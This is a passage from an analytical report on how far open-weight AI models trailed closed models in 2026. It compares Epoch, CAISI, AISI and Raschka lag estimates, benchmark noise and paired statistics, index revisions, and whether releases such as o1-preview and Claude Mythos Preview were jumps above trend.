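| Calendar time | 6.9 months | 14 points a year |

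### Why Epoch reports four months instead of seven

The last row conflicts with Epoch's own result for early 2026, which was an average gap of eight points and an average lag of only four months. There is a similar mismatch in the October 2025 edition, where Epoch reported a lag of three months but a gap of around 7 points, which is equivalent to six months at 14 points a year.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch drew many random samples from its benchmark results and refitted the index to each one. An open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the samples to count as level with an older closed model. Epoch then measured the lag from the last day on which a closed model matched in this way was still the best available. The gap in points is the difference between the two estimated scores, with no allowance for uncertainty.

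In Epoch's table, for example, the best open-weight model on 23 April 2026 was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro that day, with 159.35 points, so the gap was 7.75 points, or 6.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 153.45 points, less than two more than Kimi K2.6.

If catching up requires a higher score, Kimi has not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag is 5.2 months, counted from 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini came out and the last day on which every closed model scored below Kimi. Under the 5% rule, Kimi probably counts as level with Gemini, because the 1.85-point difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The lag then shrinks to 4.4 months, because Gemini remained the best model until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. GPT-5.2 Pro scored less than a point more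 than Gemini and led until February. If Kimi also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag is only 2.6 months. GPT-5.5 Pro is too far ahead for Kimi to count as level with it.

| How to reckon Kimi K2.6's lag on 23 April 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|
| 7.75 points at 14 points a year | 6.6 months |
| Kimi must have the higher score | 5.2 months |
| Kimi counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro | 4.4 months |
| Kimi also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.6 months |

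Epoch's average lag rises from four months to six under the stricter rule, which requires the open model to have the higher score. This explains about two of the three missing months.

The remaining difference in the example, between 5.2 and 6.6 months, arises because the frontier moves in jumps. The formula assumes that closed models improve a little every day, which would have taken them past Kimi's level of 151.6 points in early October 2025. But GPT-5 had come within 1.6 points of that level in August, and no closed model passed it until Gemini 3 Pro did in November. This effect is largest on the day of a new release. Afterwards the lag grows by a day every day while the gap stays the same, and by 28 May Kimi's lag under the stricter rule had reached 6.3 months. Over the whole period, such jumps, rounding, and a growth rate measured over a longer time could easily explain the difference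 between six months and nearly seven.

Four months is therefore a good estimate of how far back one has to go to find a closed model that is not clearly better than the best open one. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago closed models first reached the open model's level. The choice affects any conversion into task lengths. If horizons double every four months, a four-month lag means a factor of two, but a lag of nearly seven months means a factor of 3.3, close to the factor of 3 from converting eight points directly. Converting Epoch's four months into a ratio of task lengths makes the closed models' lead look smaller than Epoch's own scores suggest.

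Gaps in points have a different weakness, because they change when Epoch refits the index. In a later edition of the table, with results for models released up to August 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71 points and Kimi K2.6 has 151.0. The gap between them has grown from 7.75 points to 10.7, although neither model has changed. At 14 points a year, that would now be a lag of nine months. The lag under the stricter rule is still 5.2 months, because Kimi K2.6 still ranks above GPT-5 and below Gemini 3 Pro, and the release dates have not changed.

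## How far behind are open-weight models at the end of 2026?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in general ability. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Hacking tests and tests with secret questions showed longer lags during the year, of four to ten months, but those tests covered open-weight models older than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

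Two government institutes produced some of the longer estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models from the first half of 2026. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests general ability as well. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well overall as OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

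The table compares these results with the other estimates. The row on 17 benchmarks comes from researchers who measured how long closed models stayed ahead on each one.

| Date | Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index | average time between the best closed and open scores | 3 months, 7 points |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | each day, look back to the last closed leader that was not clearly better | 4 months, 8 points |
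| Spring 2026 | 17 benchmarks | time from a closed model's reaching a score to an open model's reaching it | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| May 2026 | CAISI, general ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | find the closed model of similar ability | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, general ability, GLM-5.2 | the same | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 | the same | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on long ones |
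| September 2026 | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | compare with earlier closed models | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking index, GLM-5.3 | find when closed models had the same score | 6–7 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | find the first closed model with the same score | 64 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | the same | 93 days |

In September, Mozilla also estimated the gap at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most of these estimates are lower than those American officials had been using. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that until July, officials took comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind.

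The rise in Epoch's figure from three months to four is not good evidence that the lag grew, because Epoch changed its method between the two studies and its 90% confidence interval for the earlier period runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The fall in CAISI's figure from eight months to six between May and July may also reflect a change in tests. CAISI's May tests included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, but its July results for GLM-5.2 did not include those puzzles.

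### The lag between releases

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights were released. He uses the Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release, the shortest lag of the five he lists. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon Ergo was 175.

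The lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out, so release-day figures make open-weight models look closer than they usually are. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. If no better open-weight model came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag reached 194 days on 3 November, fell to 64 the next day, and averaged 129 days, or a little over four months, from 27 July to 3 December. The true average may be lower, since another open-weight model could have overtaken Kimi K3 in between. An average of about four months would make Raschka's figure of three months in December fit well with Epoch's average of four months for the start of the year.

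Closed models can pull ahead quickly during these waits. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The lag is also about three months longer for people who cannot or will not use Chinese models. Amazon Ergo led the American open-weight models on 3 December with 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

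### Lags in hacking and visual reasoning

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suit people with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest suit specialists with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

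The lags were longer on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking.

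AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them. A model may also get stuck either because it doesn't know how to break through a particular defence or because it loses track of a long plan. Both lags are still shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured in internal tests in 2025.

Kimi K3's results in July depended heavily on the test. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluation company Arena, Axios reported. A week after its launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it far behind the closed models. In a cyber test called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known security holes in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest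 models used an average of 20 to run their own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 never managed to do so.

Kimi K3 completed the full attack on the simulated company once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 also got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier. The institutes switched off the closed models' filters for these comparisons, so the results measure what the models can do. An ordinary customer would get less help from the closed ones.

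In Epoch's furniture test, which measures visual reasoning, models answer questions about 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If scores rose evenly, that lag equals about 36 percentage points. On a test where scores hardly move, the same lag could amount to one or two points.

### Timing how long each lead lasts

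The study of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test and an open-weight model first reaching the same score. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it passed several levels that no model had reached before. DeepSeek-R1 passed a number of the same levels on 20 January 2025, so the lag for each of those levels was 4.3 months. Raschka's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is equivalent, at 130 days.

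The researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points on most tests, and used task lengths in minutes for METR's time horizons. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the first recorded model to reach a score may not have been the first that could. The researchers therefore dropped a threshold if a missing major model would probably have changed the lag substantially. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the same pair appeared at several thresholds. Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which thresholds to keep, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to restore a threshold. This left about 110 lags.

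Eight of the 17 benchmarks are private, meaning their makers withhold questions or answers so that developers can't train on them. In spring 2026, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on these tests and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Because the groups share no tests, their agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from a few odd benchmarks.

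WeirdML, one of the private tests, measures how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Its scores are among the more trustworthy in the study because one team runs every model through the same harness. The scores for several of the public tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, come largely from the models' own developers.

The study measures how long each lead had lasted when the release of an open-weight model ended it. Governments and security teams would rather know how long the newest closed model's lead will last, but they can't measure that yet because the lead hasn't ended. Leaving out ongoing leads would make the newest leads look short, since only the short ones would have ended.

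AISI's result has the same limit. In July, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short hacking tasks because it had caught up with models from February. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had recorded in April, and the four-month lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match them.

Timing each lead also tends to give longer lags than Raschka's method. Suppose closed models reach 50% on a test in January, 55% in March and 60% in May, and an open-weight model jumps to 60% in July. The open-weight model matches those three scores after six, four and two months, an average lag of four months. Raschka would count two months, because he looks only at the highest level the model reached. The study's eight to ten months and Raschka's 93 days therefore don't contradict each other. The difference between private and public tests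 is more informative, because the researchers measured both the same way. They found that the lag on private tests was almost twice as long.

### How a new index quadrupled the gap

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5. No model had changed, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46 and its gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Three days earlier, Franzen had reported that Kimi was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the index. On version 5, Astra was 11 points ahead of Kimi.

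Artificial Analysis removed three tests and added two, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 coding tasks from real software projects, the same day. Artificial Analysis also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a corrected selection of 1,000 questions, and updated two other tests. Private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the index, a majority for the first time.

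The published scores show where the 12 points come from:

| Test | Weight in the index | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2 (physics research problems) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests together | 50% | | | about 1 at most |

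Four new or rebuilt tests therefore account for at least 11 of the 12 points, give or take a point for rounding. Opus leads by an average of at least 22 percentage points on these tests, which make up half of the index, and the two models are almost level on the rest.

Tom's Hardware cited AA-Omniscience, which measures knowledge and how often a model makes things up, as a test on which Chinese models fell behind after the revision. That test can't explain much of the change, because the updated version lowered scores by only two points on average.

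The gap was 26 points for models that people could already download. The best of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored four points below Claude Haiku 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek's model scored 13%, and most open-weight models scored below 10%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later release date explains part of the 26-point gap, but the revision also widened it. Kimi K3, which anyone could download, scored 44 points on the old version, where the gap was at most 14 points.

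By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware does not name the version of the index, but it is almost certainly version 5, because Kimi's score of 47 is close to its earlier 46 on that version and far from its 55 on the older one. The gap grew by 15 points in about a month. Nine of those points came from new tests. The other six came from Fable 5.2 scoring seven points more than Opus 5.5 while Kimi gained one.

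### Why some tests show a larger gap

The best-supported explanation is that open-weight developers train their models for well-known tests. They may train on similar tasks, or fail to remove a test's questions from the training data. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

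The individual scores fit this explanation. On public tests of mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. On one set of competition problems, for example, DeepSeek scored 97% and Opus 92%. DeepSeek did worse than Opus on the two tests with hidden tasks that CAISI used. It scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, where Opus scored 63%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%.

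GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 and about the same as GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

Humanity's Last Exam may be another example. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was almost nine points behind Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. Artificial Analysis measured a 31-point gap on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored lower than on the old exam and Opus scored higher. If the new selection were only harder, or had only lost its faulty questions, both scores should have moved in the same direction. Kimi may have learned some of the old answers, which were public. Different test conditions could also be responsible, since the two gaps come from different sources.

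Publishing a test does not close the gap by itself. CAISI's set of hacking puzzles is public, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 32% on it, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek did not use those puzzles in its own report, so it may have had little reason to prepare for them.

Some tests are also too easy to show a gap. GLM-5.2 and the closed models that CAISI compared it with all scored 95% or more on three sets of competition mathematics problems. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. An index that gives such tests much weight will give almost any two strong models similar scores.

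Artificial Analysis dealt with this problem in CritPt by dropping 30 of its 70 physics questions, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 questions and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If Astra could solve all 30 dropped questions and Kimi 90% of them, they would score 84% and 64% on the full test, a gap of 20 points. Astra's odds of success would be about three times Kimi's in both versions, so some of the widening on harder tests comes from measuring in percentage points.

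Another possibility is that open-weight models do worse at agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. GLM-5.2's longer lag on AISI's ranges and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science support this. But the gap is just as large on HLE-Diamond, an exam of separate questions, so long tasks can't be the only cause of the lag, though they may make it worse.

Poor hosting could exaggerate the gap on private tests in particular. To keep their questions secret, testers often run an open-weight model on the servers of another company that promises not to store data, rather than through the developer's own service. WeirdML, METR's time horizons and FrontierMath all use such hosts for this reason. If the host has set the model up badly, the scores will be too low, and small faults are hard to notice.

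CAISI's results suggest that hosting is not the main reason. The institute downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce their published scores on a public science test. It still found large gaps on PortBench.

Testers also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of an early lucky result. Suppose a model's true score on a test is 48%, and chance moves its measured score by about two points either way. It has a 16% chance of reaching a 50% threshold. If five such closed models and one open model take the test, there is a 58% chance that at least one closed model reaches the threshold, so the lag will often be measured from too early a date. This makes measured lags too long in general, but it could explain the difference between private and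 public tests only if private testers leave out more open-weight models.

The private tests may favour closed models in other ways too. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and testers have to send ARC-AGI's puzzles to the closed developers' servers to run them. All three reasoning tests in the study of 17 benchmarks are private, so the longer lag it found on private tests could partly reflect open models' weak reasoning rather than the tests' secrecy. CAISI's comparison avoids some of these problems because the institute wrote PortBench, a coding test, itself. That comparison, together with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's more flattering accounts of their own models, makes training for known tests the most likely single cause. The easy tests add to the effect in any index that still includes them.

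### The test that Kimi K3.1 Pro won

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, has the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis has tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. The benchmark requires models to complete long coding tasks by themselves, and it is difficult enough that even the top model fails a third of it. An open-weight model can therefore outperform closed models at difficult agent work.

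A sceptic would answer that Moonshot must have concentrated on this kind of task, because Kimi K3 had scored only 13% a few months earlier. On FrontierCode 2.0, another coding test, but with secret tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores no more than 28%, at least 18 points below Claude Opus 5.5. But the two tests don't measure quite the same thing, since FrontierCode gives no credit for working solutions that a project's maintainers would reject.

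Whether the lead is useful depends on how Kimi achieved it. If Kimi had memorised the tasks, it would do much worse on similar work it had never seen. If Moonshot trained it on a wide range of command-line work, as the company's account of training on hundreds of kinds of task suggests, people who need that work done can download the best available model. For them, a new closed system that scored 75% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be only 8 points ahead of Kimi, even if it led by 30 points on HLE-Diamond.

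## When is a gain more than noise and ordinary progress?

A gain over open-weight models shows that a system is better only if it exceeds the measurement error, and to count as a leap it must also exceed the usual rate of progress. If a closed system beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by eight points on a coding test, it might be the better model, or it might have been lucky with the tasks. Even if it were better, closed models might ordinarily gain eight points in a few months.

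### How much luck is in a benchmark score

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 of them, but its makers could have written 70 others of the same kind, and any model would have scored a little higher or lower on those. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. If a model solves a share p of n tasks,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPT-6 Astra's 63% on the 70 tasks has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. The true score is within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so Astra's true score could be from 51% to 75%. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5's 68% on it has a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a range of 65% to 71%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 14 times as many questions make it almost four times smaller.

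The formula assumes one attempt at each task. Running every task several times reduces the luck in the attempts, but not the luck in which tasks the makers chose. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Epoch's furniture test has 60 photographs from only three builds, so a model that misunderstands one build may get a third of the test wrong. The real error is then larger than the formula gives for 60 questions.

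More questions don't help when the test is faulty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, an exam on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a two-point lead may only mean that one model's answers match more of the mistakes.

### Two models on the same questions

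On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, four points below Astra. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 8.2 points, so a four-point gap could easily be noise. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%, 25 points below Opus 5.5. That gap is about three standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

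This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests, but they took the same one. Models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores without changing the difference between them much. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models' results on each task.

Two models' score ranges can overlap widely even when a task-by-task comparison suggests that one model is better. Suppose model A solves 42 of the 70 tasks and model B solves 35. Their scores are 60% and 50%, with ranges of 48% to 72% and 38% to 62%. Suppose also that both models solve 34 of the tasks and neither solves 27. They then differ on nine tasks, and A solves eight of those. If the models were equally good, each of the nine would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1, in either direction, would happen only about 4% of the time.

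In a paired comparison, the standard error depends on how often the two models disagree:

standard error of the difference = √((share of tasks only one model solves − difference²) / n)

With the same rate of disagreement on a longer test, the figures are as follows.

| Standard error | 70 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One score of 50% | 6.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Difference between 60% and 50%, different tasks | 8.4 points | 2.2 points |
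| Difference between 60% and 50%, same tasks | 4.1 points | 1.1 points |

Pairing halves the error here, as much as using four times as many tasks would. How much it helps in practice depends on how similar the two models are. Outsiders can pair results only if the tester publishes them for each task, not just the totals.

### Overlapping intervals on the ECI

Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an ECI score of 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 (interval 155.8 to 167.5). The intervals overlap by about 3.5 points, but that doesn't mean the models may be equally capable.

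Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when the errors are independent. The intervals separate only if the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins of error. But one score is unlikely to be far too low while the other is far too high, so when the margins are equal, a gap of about 1.4 times one margin is enough to be statistically significant.

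The errors are probably not independent either. If Epoch's fit overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, every model tested on that benchmark gets too high a score. This error shifts the scores of Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro in the same direction, so it mostly cancels when we compare them.

GPT-5's interval suggests that this shared error is large. Epoch fixes the scale by setting GPT-5 at exactly 150, yet gives it an interval from 146.4 to 157.6, which is hard to explain as uncertainty about GPT-5 alone. The intervals for different models are also lopsided in nearly the same way. They extend above the score by 7.6 points for GPT-5, 7.7 for Kimi K2.6 and 8.1 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but below it by only 3 to 4 points for all three.

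If these are 90% intervals, the standard error of the 7.75-point gap depends on how strongly the two errors move together:

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 points | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 points | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 points | 3.6 |

GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would be doubtful if the models' scores shared no error, but it is fairly secure if they share a moderate amount. Epoch's lag estimates handle shared error properly because they compare the models within each random sample of the benchmark results, where it is the same in both scores.

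Not all of the error is shared, though. The gap widened by three points when Epoch refitted the index, about what one would expect from the middle row of the table. A nine-point threshold would have been met after the refit but not before.

Time horizons were noisier still by 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, twice as long as GPT-5.2 had managed two months earlier, but the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range is 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months, so we couldn't tell from this measurement whether a model was half a year ahead of the trend or half a year behind it. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker, who thought that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

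### Measuring a jump in years

Once a gain is clearly real, the remaining question is how much of it was due anyway. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, worked out a way to answer this for older technologies. A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), is abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led people to expect, measured by how many years early it arrived:

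discontinuity = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly progress − years since the old record

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once has no discontinuity.

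AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents between ten and a hundred years of progress, and large if it represents at least a hundred. A researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, a new point that falls off the trend line is not very surprising.

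The project found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years across 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a message. Grace (2020) counts another five events with robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years.

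These counts exaggerate how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have them. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* instead started from a list of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would have a large and robust discontinuity, which its author thought might be too high.

Neither of the two AI cases in the study qualified. The best chess programs never made more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, didn't either, although there were only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

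The ten-year threshold is far too high for today's AI models. At 14 ECI points a year, a single release would have to add 140 points to meet it, but the record rose by only about 33 points in the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. AI Impacts' formula is still useful for models, but its results are months of progress rather than years.

### Was o1-preview a jump?

In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, raised the ECI record from 130.0 to 135.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released twelve weeks earlier, had held the previous record. How far ahead of trend this gain was depends on which trend it is compared with.

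| Earlier trend | Points a year | Time to gain 5.9 points | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 1.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Epoch's rate before April 2024 | 8 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Epoch's rate since September 2024 | 14 | 5 months | 10 weeks |

The 3.2 points a year come from AI Impacts' method of drawing a line between the first and last points of a period. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and the record rose by only four points in the next fifteen months. A line that starts at GPT-4 is bound to look flat, because GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out. Epoch's 8 points a year is the fairer rate because it must include some of the climb up to GPT-4. The rate of 14 points a year relies on hindsight, because nobody had seen it in September 2024 and o1-preview's own jump marks the start of that faster period.

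The 1.6-year figure is also sensitive to GPT-4's score, which is uncertain, with an interval from 121.5 to 134. If GPT-4 had scored 128 instead of 126, the earlier rate would have been half as high, and o1-preview would have been 3.5 years ahead.

The choice of trend matters as much for ships. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster and fits the earlier ships as well.

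The best estimate of o1-preview's jump is half a year of progress, or about four ECI points more than the trend would have added in twelve weeks. Models of that period have uncertainty intervals of about eight points, so chance could explain some of the four, unless most of the error is shared across models. The stronger evidence for the jump is that the record kept rising faster afterward than it had before.

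### What an ordinary step looks like

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year. Since then, OpenAI's o1 has led the longest, at just over three months.

An ordinary new leader beats the previous one by about two ECI points. Progress of 14 points a year amounts to 1.9 points in seven weeks, and dividing the 33 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro by the 17 changes of leader also gives about two. o1-preview's gain was three times the usual gain.

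The latest steps in Epoch AI's table, counted from GPT-5 in August 2025 and limited to released models, all kept close to the trend:

| New record | Date | Gain in points | Days since the last record | Days the gain takes at 14 points a year | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.5 | 103 | 90 | −13 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 0.7 | 23 | 19 | −4 days |
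| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 1.7 | 56 | 44 | −12 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 0.7 | 14 | 19 | +5 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 1.1 | 14 | 29 | +15 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 1.6 | 49 | 42 | −7 days |

None of these six models was more than about two weeks ahead. None was clearly better than the one before it either, since even a standard error of two points is larger than most of the gains. The progress is clear only over several steps, such as from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores more than nine points higher.

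Closed models led open-weight models by an average of 8 points in early 2026, which is about four ordinary steps, so the next closed leader would normally have been about 10 points ahead on the day of its release. A company could truthfully have advertised that model as far beyond anything people could download, even though its gain was ordinary. Because progress has become faster, a jump also has to be bigger to stand out. Gaining 5.9 points in twelve weeks put o1-preview six months ahead of trend, but the same gain today would put a model ten weeks ahead.

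### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the most disputed case since o1-preview. AISI recorded one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, which put the model above the earlier trend. METR's chart showed a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version and prompted many alarmed posts.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the alarm unjustified. He accepted that Mythos was much better at coding than earlier models. But METR's chart covers only software tasks, and its 50% success threshold is too low for anyone who needs reliable work. Marcus suspected that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and from checking the results, and that it would carry over poorly to fields where nobody can formally check an answer. He wrote that Mythos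 was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, a broader measure, citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam.

The objection to the 50% success bar is a good argument against the idea that Mythos could replace engineers, but a weaker one against the claim of a jump, because METR applied the same bar to the earlier models. Marcus himself notes that the chart for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level.

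METR's result is weak evidence of a jump for a different reason. It is only a lower bound, "at least 16" hours, so it fits both ordinary progress and a model far ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February, and if horizons double every four months, the trend for April was about 17 hours.

The ECI can't rule out a jump in hacking, because a general index dilutes a gain in a single field. If hacking counts for a tenth of the index, a model that is a year ahead of trend in hacking and on trend elsewhere will be only about five weeks ahead overall, or 1.4 points. The error in a single model's score is larger than that, so Marcus and AISI can both be right.

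Later evidence has strengthened AISI's case. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Models Crack ‘Hardest’ UK Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that on 1 December AISI called the rate of progress in hacking since April striking and found no evidence that it would slow down. If Mythos Preview's result had been luck, later models would have fallen back towards the old trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in the same month as Mythos, so the gain was not limited to one company. Mythos Preview was therefore more than ordinary progress in hacking, and it was probably an early point on a faster trend rather than a single leap. AI Impacts treats such cases similarly. It counts the first point above the line as a discontinuity and starts a new trend if the next points continue at the faster pace. Nobody has shown that Mythos was ahead of trend in general ability.

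### The cryptography results

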